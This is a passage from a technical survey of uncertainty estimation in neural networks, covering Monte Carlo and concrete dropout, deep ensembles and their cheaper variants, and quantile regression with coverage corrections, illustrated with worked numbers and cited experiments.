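Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which the masks belong to the prior. The model then assumes in advance that some weights are zero. Training finds a single best M, and the masks used at prediction time are drawn from the prior, without updating on the data. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) also treats the noise as part of the prior, and shows that multiplying Gaussian weights by random noise gives a kind of prior that statisticians already use to shrink unneeded weights. This interpretation explains Osband's result well, because there is no reason to expect the spread to shrink with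 more data if the data never affect the probabilities of the masks.

### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. They explain that a network with a fixed rate can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and it can't shrink them far without fitting the data badly. They instead learn a separate rate for each layer during training.

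This requires a term that ordinary dropout training can omit. The divergence of q from the prior also contains −K · H(r), where K is the number of units that can be dropped and H(r) is the entropy of the coin toss. With natural logarithms, H(r) is 0.693 at r = 0.5 and 0 at r = 0. This term favours r = 0.5, while fitting the data usually favours a lower rate. The training loss divides the divergence by N, so the preference for 0.5 weakens as the dataset grows. For a layer of 1,024 units, the advantage of r = 0.5 over r = 0 is 1,024 × 0.693 ≈ 710. Dividing by N reduces this to 71 with ten training examples and 0.07 with 10,000.

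Gradient descent can't adjust r directly, because a unit is either on or off and a tiny change in r usually changes nothing. Gal and colleagues therefore replace each coin toss with a smooth function of r and a random number u between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid( [log(r / (1 − r)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / t )

where sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), t is a small constant, and the unit's output is multiplied by 1 − z. With r = 0.2 and t = 0.1, u = 0.5 gives z of about 0.000001, which leaves the unit on, and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997, which switches it off. Values of u close to 0.8 give something in between.

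Gal and colleagues tested the method on points scattered around a straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates fell from close to 0.5 with ten points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate goes to zero as the data grow without limit, so the epistemic uncertainty disappears, as it should.

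The spread may shrink too slowly, though. In Osband's simple network, lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves the spread, while a thousand times as much data would reduce the exact posterior's standard deviation by a factor of about 32. The comparison is only rough, because a deep network can also reduce its spread in other ways, such as sharing the prediction among more units. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout has no guarantee of how fast it converges or how close it is to exact inference.

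Optimizing the objective can also produce a bad dropout rate. In one experiment in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a worse likelihood on test data. The problem disappeared under other assumptions about the noise or with far more data. Learning the rates also doesn't answer Le Folgoc's objection, because q still consists of the same points with different probabilities. And each layer has one rate for all inputs, so the masks vary no more where data are missing than where they are plentiful.

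### A gap in the data

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the spread of dropout's predictions widens where data are missing. They generated 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out those between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared dropout with a Gaussian process and with a small Bayesian network sampled by the No-U-Turn version of HMC.

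The Gaussian process and the sampled network both became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout's variance was nearly constant. Adding more noise to the data increased dropout's variance, but it was still no larger in the gap than elsewhere. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors inside the hole, but its variance was the same there as outside.

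This doesn't contradict the carbon dioxide experiment, in which the spread of a ReLU network grew far from the data. In a gap with data on both sides, the units' contributions need not grow, so the spread across masks need not grow either.

Retraining the network from different random starting weights gave noticeably different curves, but the variance was equally flat each time. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions from several of these runs, the uncertainty widened in the gap, because the networks disagreed there but agreed where there were data. The combined uncertainty resembled that of the two Bayesian methods, and the resemblance was even closer without dropout in training. The widening therefore came from training several networks, which removes most of dropout's saving in computation.

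The experiments were small, and the one-dimensional networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units. The dropout rate was always 0.15, so the experiments did not test learned rates. The dropout networks also used ReLU units while the sampled network used tanh, which makes the comparison less direct. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method entirely, and advise against treating its spread as epistemic uncertainty without checking it.

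### What it is still useful for

If a network already uses dropout, Monte Carlo dropout requires no retraining and only one set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate, and the passes can run in parallel. Averaging predictions over dropout masks was also slightly more accurate than the usual method of scaling the weights.

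The spread across passes can be used to pick out inputs for a person to check. Gal and Ghahramani trained a digit classifier with dropout before its last layer, then showed it a handwritten 1 rotated to twelve angles. It classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For an image in the middle of the sequence, the probabilities from individual passes ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, so a system that sent high-spread images to a person would have sent that one.

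This use only requires the spread to be higher for doubtful inputs than for easy ones. Its absolute size is less trustworthy and can be too large as well as too small. For example, Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* that dropout was underconfident in a model of turbulent flow. Held-out data can show whether to scale the spread up or down, but if the spread is no larger in a gap in the training data than elsewhere, multiplying it by a constant will not change that.

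## Why do deep ensembles work, and what does their disagreement measure?

In the experiment with a gap in the data, the uncertainty widened in the gap only when several networks trained from different random starting weights were combined. A deep ensemble relies solely on the disagreement between such networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a non-Bayesian method that needs few changes to ordinary training. Other methods are now usually compared against it, but researchers still dispute what the disagreement means.

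### The recipe

1. Choose the number of networks, M, and give each its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
2. Train each network separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, to minimise the negative log-likelihood.
3. Average the M predictive distributions, with equal weights.

For classification, this means averaging the softmax probabilities of ordinary classifiers. For regression, each network needs two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the loss for one training example is

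½ · log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term. If the squared errors on some kind of input average 9, the loss is lowest at σ² = 9, so the network learns the noise level from its own errors. The average of the M Gaussians is usually not Gaussian, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Its variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, as in the five-model example in the first section.

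The original recipe also includes optional adversarial training, which adds a copy of each training example, shifted slightly in a direction that increases the loss. This helped on images of handwritten digits, but on images of house numbers the benefit faded as the ensemble grew.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network had an error rate of 22.2% and a negative log-likelihood of 0.959. An ensemble of five networks reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and an ensemble of ten to 18.7% and 0.789. Five networks gave almost 90% of the reduction in negative log-likelihood that ten did.

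On ten regression datasets, the ensembles had likelihoods similar to or better than those of Monte Carlo dropout, but their mean predictions were sometimes worse. On the Energy dataset, for example, the ensemble had a negative log-likelihood of 1.38 and a root-mean-square error of 2.09, compared with 1.99 and 1.66 for dropout. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the larger errors to training for likelihood instead of squared error. The dropout networks used one noise variance for all inputs, so some of the ensembles' gain in likelihood may come from learning a variance for each input rather than from combining networks.

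They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The ensemble's uncertainty rose as it gained members, while dropout still gave confident predictions for some of the letters. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Why the starting weights matter

A deep ensemble needs a loss with many good solutions so that its members can disagree. A large network has many such solutions, like the two that recognise boats by their hulls or by the water around them, and the starting weights largely determine which one training finds. In the earlier regression example with a single weight, the loss has only one minimum, so every network would end with the same weight and the members would never disagree, even though the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.32.

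Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of networks obtained in different ways. Networks saved during a single training run, or sampled around its final solution, often had quite different weights but made similar predictions. Predictions differed more between networks trained from different starting weights. Changing the starting weights affected the predictions more than changing the order of the training data.

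This explains why an ensemble can do better than a Gaussian fitted around one solution, but training from separate starts does not always produce different functions. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions about items linked in a graph, such as papers that cite one another. These networks learned very similar functions from every start. Ensembling improved their likelihood slightly, mainly by making the predictions more accurate.

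### Why resampling the data often hurts

Older kinds of ensemble often use the bootstrap to make their members differ. Each member trains on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original N. The chance that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N, so each member trains on only about 63% of the original examples.

Bootstrapping is worthwhile when every member would otherwise be identical, as in the single-weight regression. Large networks already differ because of their starting weights, and they usually predict better with more data, so the bootstrap makes them less accurate and adds variety they may not need. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse. In *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022), bootstrapped networks had errors 3% to 38% larger than those of an ordinary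 deep ensemble on all eight simulated regression problems.

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) reports no improvement from the bootstrap on CIFAR-10 either. Its baseline was an ensemble whose members each include a fixed random network, which adds variety without removing data. The paper's explanation is that CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise and the ensembles had only ten members, so the result may not apply to noisier problems.

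### The Bayesian reading

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that an ensemble is a sensible way to estimate the Bayesian model average when a practitioner can use only a few settings of the weights, typically 10 to 100. A second setting from the same mode makes nearly the same predictions as the first, so it adds little to the estimate, while one from another mode can add a lot. By this reasoning, a deep ensemble may approximate the average better than a method that samples one mode thoroughly.

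If training includes the usual penalty on large weights, each ensemble member ends near a peak of the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, describes ensemble members this way. But the members are not equivalent to posterior samples, because they leave out the spread around each peak and are all weighted equally, however much posterior probability surrounds each one.

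Gillis and Trappenberg describe anchored ensembling, a modification by Tim Pearce and others that brings the members closer to posterior samples. The penalty pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior, its anchor, instead of towards zero. In the single-weight example with nine observations, a member with anchor a ends at (18 + a)/10, so the members' variance is 0.01, a tenth of the correct posterior variance. Also adding fresh random noise to each member's observations would raise the variance to exactly 0.1.

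Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead attributed the success of ensembles to model combination. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and it puts more of its weight on one model as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining all its members, so it can represent functions that no single member can, which helps when none of the candidates is true. They also warned that even exact Bayesian averaging might fail on unfamiliar data, and the HMC experiments later showed that it can.

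### Is an ensemble just a larger network?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the disagreement gives information that a single larger network could not. They trained ensembles with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on images of the same classes that came from new collections or had added blur, fog or other corruptions.

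The members disagreed more on the shifted images, but each member was also less confident there. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members' average uncertainty was the same, and found almost the same disagreement on both. If disagreement were a separate signal of unfamiliarity, it should have stayed higher on the shifted images, as it does in an example they worked out with exact Bayesian inference. They conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples, but they take no position on whether an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average.

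Ensemble members' disagreement on an input, measured as the variance of their predictions, equals the amount by which averaging those predictions improves on the members' mean Brier score. Suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the answer is yes. Their Brier scores, summed over both answers, are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. The averaged prediction is 0.7 and scores 0.18, an improvement of 0.08. The variance of the members' predictions, summed the same way, is also 0.08. The two quantities would also be equal if the answer were no, and they are equal for any set of predictions.

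Abe and colleagues then asked whether a larger network improves the same predictions as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. The correlation would be about as high between two ensembles, or two single networks, of matching accuracy.

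Ensembles also showed no special resistance to shifted data. A single network's performance on familiar images largely predicts its performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend, even when they combined different architectures.

These experiments used shifted images of familiar classes, so they do not establish how ensembles behave on new classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one larger network to perform as well can be hard.

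### A theorem about wide models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a similar result for a simplified kind of network. A random-feature model has the form

h(x) = (1/√D) · Σᵢ θᵢ · φ(ωᵢ, x)

where i runs from 1 to D. With ReLU features, φ(ωᵢ, x) is max(0, ωᵢ · x), and h is a network with one hidden layer of D units. The hidden weights ωᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights θᵢ. The model is overparameterised, which means that D is larger than the number of training examples, N. Many settings of θ then fit the data exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent from zero does. Ensemble members share the training data but have different random features.

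The theorem makes two main assumptions. Extreme feature values must be rare enough, a condition that typical smooth units with Gaussian weights meet. And with probability 1, any N or more random features must be able to fit any labels on the training examples. Exact ReLU units fail the second condition, because there is a small chance that every unit is off for some example, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to the ReLU meet it. Under these assumptions:

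*For every input, the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of one model with infinitely many features.*

Earlier proofs assumed that the features behave like Gaussian variables. Dern and colleagues avoid this assumption because a ReLU unit's values at different inputs are closely related. Its values at enough training points can determine its hidden weights, and therefore its value at every input.

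The theorem immediately gives a meaning to the members' variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean is now the prediction of the infinitely wide model, so

variance of the members at x = average of [one member's prediction at x − infinitely wide model's prediction at x]²

The variance therefore measures how much we would expect one member's prediction to change if the model became infinitely wide. This formula does not imply that the variance matches the uncertainty from having too little data.

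The two do match, up to a constant, when the features are Gaussian. The variance is then

v(x) · c / (D − N − 1)

where v(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and c depends on the fitted function but not on x. The disagreement then ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian variance would, but its size also depends on the width of the members. With 6 training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 makes the disagreement about ten times smaller, although the data and v(x) stay the same. With ReLU features even the ranking can differ. In an experiment with 6 examples and 200 features, the members' variance and the Gaussian process variance had clearly different shapes.

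Finite models behave similarly. An ensemble of four models with 200 features each makes about the same predictions as one model with 800 features. With a small penalty λ on the output weights, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model is at most proportional to λ.

The theorem does not cover real networks, which also learn their hidden layers and so can change their features completely during training. Dern and colleagues tested ordinary ReLU networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices. Once the members were wide enough, large ensembles predicted nearly the same values as one large network, though the change with width was less sharp than for random features. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights had about the same error. These were small regression networks, so the strongest evidence for large image classifiers still comes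 from the experiments of Abe and colleagues.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes a related effect, in which networks disagree less with each other as they get wider. The effect appears in networks ranging from small ones to ResNets and vision transformers. Kirsch's explanation is that a wide network already works like an average of many smaller ones. If single members have a variance of 2, the averages of independent groups of ten have a variance of 0.2, even with no additional data. As evidence, he split large networks into different sub-models, which recovered some of the lost disagreement.

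### How much comes from the data?

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They estimate epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, with a version of the bootstrap that gives each training example a random weight instead of leaving some out. Every network therefore still trains on all the data. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the exact Bayesian mutual information tends to 1 as the data grow without limit.

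A network trained on reweighted data depends on both the weights of the examples and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate accordingly:

bootstrap estimate = resampling part + seed part

The resampling part is how much predictions differ between resampled datasets after averaging over seeds. The seed part is how much predictions differ between seeds on the same dataset, averaged over datasets. A deep ensemble measures this difference between seeds on the original dataset.

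They calculated both parts on four tasks. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ISIC, which has 900 training images of skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one. For AG News, which has 120,000 news articles in four categories, they fine-tuned a small language model. The CIFAR-10 experiment needed ten reweighted datasets with ten networks trained on each, plus an ordinary ensemble of ten.

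| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling part relative to seed part | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble relative to seed part | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation of ensemble with seed part | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger on every task, and the ensembles followed it closely. Combining the first two rows suggests that an ensemble captures roughly 54% of the full estimate on ISIC and 78% on CIFAR-10. The true shares may be higher, because averaging over ten seeds (only four for ImageNet) leaves some seed randomness, which probably inflates the resampling part.

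### Do these results conflict?

The measurements are compatible. Dern and colleagues study members that differ only in their random features, and Jain and Bates find that ensembles capture randomness from training. The conflict is over whether this randomness counts as epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense, and Jain and Bates's theorem gives that view less support than it first appears to.

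Their theorem assumes that the model is correctly specified, so that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities, and identifiable, so that only one setting does. With enough data, successful training then reaches the same weights from every starting point, so the seed part is zero and the resampling part is the whole estimate. In the single-weight regression, for example, resampling the nine observations gives the weight a variance of about 0.1, close to the exact posterior variance, while a deep ensemble gives zero.

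In large networks, by contrast, the seed part is bigger than the resampling part. The theorem therefore shows that the bootstrap estimate is right for models in which deep ensembles would measure no uncertainty, but leaves open whether the seed part is Bayesian uncertainty in models where the seeds matter. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

They also suggest that a bigger ensemble may make predictions less uncertain than more data would. This fits the theorem of Dern and colleagues, because averaging more members reduces the error due to random starts, much as widening the network would. But more data may also reduce the seed's contribution to the uncertainty. Jain and Bates did not vary dataset size, and disagreement fell as data were added in most of the scaling experiments described earlier.

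Disagreement can still be a useful warning. It often rises where data are missing, as it did in the gap experiment, and the Gaussian case explains why it might. Its size is harder to interpret because it depends on the network's width as well as the data. A practitioner can use disagreement to rank inputs, but should check the ranking and the scale against held-out data before treating it as a measure of ignorance.

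### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation and storage as one. Training them in parallel saves time but not computation. Most versions that need less computation or storage have the networks share weights or a training run, which also makes them more alike.

BatchEnsemble, which Yeming Wen and others introduced in 2020, gives all members one shared weight matrix W in each layer. Member k multiplies each entry of W by a product of two numbers of its own:

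weight from input j to output i = Wᵢⱼ · rₖ[i] · sₖ[j]

A BatchEnsemble member can scale whole inputs and outputs of a layer, but it cannot change individual connections independently. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while four BatchEnsemble members need 266,240, which is 1.6% more than one network. All the members can make their predictions in one batch.

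*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks. In the table, disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all members make the same predictions, and AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, house numbers | AUROC |
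|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.237 | – | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble was barely distinguishable from one network. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, its members had almost identical weights and almost never disagreed. Wen's original experiments, which used wider networks and much longer training, gave better results. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that improvement to the larger networks, but they have not repeated the experiments at that scale.

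In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. In one test, they removed examples with extreme values of two features from the Californian housing training data and put them in the test set. The epistemic variance was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's greater disagreement was not clearly better, because both methods had a mean squared error of about 0.03. Both therefore overstated their average uncertainty, the deep ensemble by more. However, the deep ensemble had a slightly better likelihood, and a few extreme inputs may account for much of its average variance.

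A snapshot ensemble needs only one training run. The method lowers the learning rate until the network settles, saves a copy, then raises the rate sharply to push the network elsewhere, and repeats the cycle. This reduces training time but not storage or prediction time. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the copies usually stay in the same region of the loss landscape, so they differ less than networks trained from separate starts. Fort and colleagues also found less variety among networks sampled in cycles from one start.

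A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network trains several ensemble members inside one network. During training it receives, for example, three unrelated images at once and classifies each with a separate output. This encourages three nearly separate subnetworks to form. To make a prediction, the network receives three copies of the same image, and the three outputs are averaged. This takes about as much computation as one ordinary prediction. The subnetworks divide a fixed number of weights, so each additional member leaves less capacity for the others.

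Other designs share the early layers and train separate copies of the later ones. Sharing more layers reduces computation but also limits how much the members can disagree. If only the last layer is separate, all the members use the same features, so they can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs in the same way as the last-layer methods described earlier.

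## How does quantile regression produce intervals without a probability model?

Quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, trains a model to output the ends of an interval directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution of outcomes. In a deep ensemble for regression, by contrast, each network predicts a mean and a variance, on the assumption that outcomes follow a Gaussian around the predicted mean.

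Let F(y | x) be the probability that the outcome is at most y when the input is x. The conditional quantile at level τ is the smallest y for which F(y | x) is at least τ. If 95% of food deliveries with input x arrive within 40 minutes, the 95% quantile for x is 40 minutes. The 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% interval, whose width can vary with the input.

### The pinball loss

The training data usually contain only one outcome for each input, so there are no known quantiles to use as targets. The pinball loss solves this problem by penalising errors unequally. For a prediction q and an outcome y, it is

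τ · (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) · (q − y) otherwise

At level 0.9, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9 and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1, so the best prediction is one that most outcomes fall below. At level 0.5, the two errors have equal losses, and the best prediction is the median.

To see why the minimum is exactly at the quantile, raise q by a tiny amount h. With probability 1 − F(q | x) the outcome is above q, and the loss falls by τh. With probability F(q | x) it is below q, and the loss rises by (1 − τ)h. The average change is

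h · [(1 − τ) · F(q | x) − τ · (1 − F(q | x))] = h · [F(q | x) − τ]

The derivative of the average loss with respect to q is negative while F(q | x) is less than τ, so raising q lowers the loss, and positive once F(q | x) exceeds τ. For any continuous F, the average loss is therefore lowest where F(q | x) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

### Training a network for it

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, used a small network with two outputs, one for the 5% quantile and one for the 95%. Each output has its own pinball loss, and the two share all the earlier layers. Training takes about as much computation as for an ordinary network, and a single forward pass gives the interval.

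Some users want more than one interval. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) gave a network 99 outputs, for the quantile levels from 1% to 99%. Simultaneous quantile regression, proposed in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (2018), instead makes the level an input. Each time the algorithm uses a training example, it draws a random level between 0 and 1, feeds it to the network along with x, and applies the pinball loss for that level. The trained network can give the quantile at any level.

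*Generative Quantile Bayesian Prediction* (Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov, 2025) uses implicit quantile networks, which also take the quantile level as an input. Feeding such a network uniformly random levels produces random draws from its predictive distribution.

### A skewed outcome

Suppose the wait for a repair follows an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 days, so most waits are short and a few are very long. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood would at best learn this mean and standard deviation, and its 90% interval would run from −6.4 to 26.4 days. The true 5% and 95% quantiles are 0.5 and 30 days.

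The Gaussian interval contains 92.9% of the waits, so it would pass a coverage check. But its lower end is an impossible wait time, and all the waits it misses are longer than its upper end. These make up 7.1% of waits instead of the intended 5%, which matters to anyone planning for long waits.

Schweizer and colleagues found a similar advantage on solar and wind power data, which are never negative and often close to zero. They corrected all the intervals on held-out data, then scored them by width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. On one solar series, quantile regression scored 0.22 and the best ensemble scored 0.38. However, the ensembles measured only disagreement between networks, so the comparison does not show how a network that predicts a Gaussian variance would have done. In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, such a network was also well calibrated on the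 regression benchmarks.

### Crossing quantiles and thin tails

The pinball loss does not force the 95% output to be above the 5% output. If they come out in the wrong order, the quantiles have crossed and the interval makes no sense. Crossing is more likely between neighbouring levels. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the 5% and 95% quantiles are 3.29 apart, but the 50% and 51% quantiles are only 0.025 apart, so a small estimation error can reverse them.

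Romano and colleagues found that their 5% and 95% outputs rarely crossed. Removing the crossings after training shortened the uncorrected intervals by about 5% on average and left the coverage about the same. Nareklishvili and colleagues describe preventing crossing during training, either by penalizing quantiles in the wrong order or by using an architecture that keeps them in order. For example, a network can output the lowest quantile and a series of positive steps, each of which is added to the previous quantile to get the next. Learning all quantile levels together, as simultaneous quantile regression does, also makes crossing less common but does not rule it out.

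Extreme quantiles are hard to learn because few outcomes lie beyond them. With 1,000 training examples, only about one should exceed its 99.9% quantile. A Gaussian model uses all the data to estimate the mean and variance, and then calculates the tail from them. If the noise is Gaussian, estimating the 95% quantile of a single distribution from the ranked outcomes takes about 1.9 times as many observations as fitting a Gaussian to reach the same accuracy. The ratio is 3.8 for the 99% quantile and 15 for the 99.9% quantile.

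### Why the intervals cover too little

Quantile networks often miss their target coverage on new data. The uncorrected 90% intervals of Romano and colleagues covered an average of 88.5% of outcomes across 11 datasets. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, found much larger shortfalls. They trained models to predict only the 90% quantile, so 90% of new outcomes should have fallen below the prediction. The table shows the percentage that did, for a linear model and for networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 512 units. For the last column, they trained only the output layer of the larger network.

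| Dataset | Training examples | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| School achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Medical spending | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |
| Bicycle rentals | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |

The cause is overfitting. A network flexible enough to pass through every training outcome brings the pinball loss to zero at every level, so its 5% and 95% outputs are the same on the training data. Each output is then a guess at the outcome itself, and new outcomes fall above it about as often as below. Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many more weights than training examples, where coverage tends to 50% whatever the target. Romano and colleagues used dropout and stopped training early to limit overfitting, which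 probably explains part of their better coverage.

Even a linear model of the correct form, with ten times as many examples as weights, covers too little. For Gaussian inputs, d weights and n examples, Bai and colleagues prove that when d/n is small, a quantile above the median has

coverage ≈ τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

With τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, this is 0.86. The formula holds for any smooth noise distribution.

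Quantile estimates that are too high for some inputs and too low for others don't cancel out in average coverage. Suppose the noise is standard Gaussian, so the 90% quantile is 1.28, and the estimate is 0.5 too high for half the inputs and 0.5 too low for the rest. Coverage is 96.3% for the first half and 78.3% for the second, so the average is 87.3%, below the 90% target. Outcomes become rarer farther into the tail, so raising the estimate by 0.5 adds less coverage than lowering it by 0.5 removes.

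Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated a linear model with 90 inputs and 300 examples, and more than 20% of new outcomes exceeded the model's estimated 90% quantile. The formula gives 22%. One of their remedies is to train at a higher quantile level than the target. By the formula, training at 94.4% would give 90% coverage when d/n is 0.1.

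To choose the level without the formula, they leave out each example in turn and check whether a model fitted to the others covers it. This would normally require n separate fits, but they show how to get all n answers for linear quantile regression in about the time one fit takes. When d/n is much above 0.1, even the highest level covers too little, so they also have to penalise large weights. Their shortcut relies on the model being linear. For networks, researchers usually hold back some data and use them to shift both ends of the interval, a conformal correction that guarantees average coverage.

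### What the two outputs do far from the data

When there is plenty of training data near an input, the gap between the 5% and 95% outputs approaches the true spread of outcomes there, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. But if a region contains only one training example, a flexible network can reduce the loss on that example to zero by making both outputs equal its outcome. The interval then has zero width at that example, even though there is little evidence about the spread of outcomes there.

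The pinball loss does not directly constrain the outputs where there are no training examples. Far enough in any direction, each output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate. If the upper output rises by 2 per unit of distance and the lower one by 1, the interval widens, but if the rates are reversed, it narrows until the outputs cross. Both rates are side effects of fitting the training data, so a wide interval far from that data would be due to chance.

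Schweizer and colleagues tested this by training a forecasting network on a clean sine wave, then adding two new waves to the signal in the test period. The network's quantile intervals stayed too narrow, and none of the corrections they tried brought coverage up to the target. Monte Carlo dropout did better when corrections scaled its intervals by the spread of its predictions. The result is weak evidence for dropout, because the test used one artificial series with 216 test points and dropout's spread did not widen in the gap experiment described earlier. It is better evidence that quantile outputs can fail to respond to an unfamiliar signal.

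### Adding the missing uncertainty

*Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* proposes orthonormal certificates, a separate method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The certificates are linear functions of the trained network's last hidden layer, and they are trained to output zero on every training example. A constraint keeps the functions different from one another and stops them from being zero everywhere. A large output on a new input signals that the input's features are unlike those seen in training. The certificates need little extra computation, but the paper tested them only on image classification and did not combine them with quantile intervals. Like last-layer Bayesian methods, they miss unfamiliar inputs that the network maps to familiar features.

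Ensembles offer another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but averaging the outputs of several quantile networks discards the differences between them. If five networks predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for the upper end of an interval, the average is 10, the same as if all five had predicted 10. The method has to widen the interval explicitly to account for the spread.

Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, do this by adding two terms to a central prediction:

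upper end = prediction + γ₁ · quantile width + γ₂ · ensemble width

To get the lower end, the method subtracts the corresponding widths. It tries many ratios γ₂/γ₁, scales the interval for each to reach the target coverage on validation data, and then keeps the ratio with the lowest pinball loss. In simulations with constant noise, quantile regression alone fell below the target coverage where data were sparse. The ensemble alone fell slightly below it where data were plentiful and gave intervals that were too wide elsewhere. Combining the two kept coverage close to the target throughout.

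On 17 real datasets, combining deep ensembles with simultaneous quantile regression made calibrated 95% intervals 28.6% narrower than those from the ensembles alone and 13.4% narrower than those from quantile regression alone. The epistemic term may account for only part of this improvement. In the main experiments, which used models such as random forests, quantile regression on the outcomes gave intervals 28.3% wider than CLEAR's, while quantile regression on the errors of a central prediction gave intervals only 3% wider. Most of the improvement in those experiments therefore came from modelling the errors instead of the outcomes.

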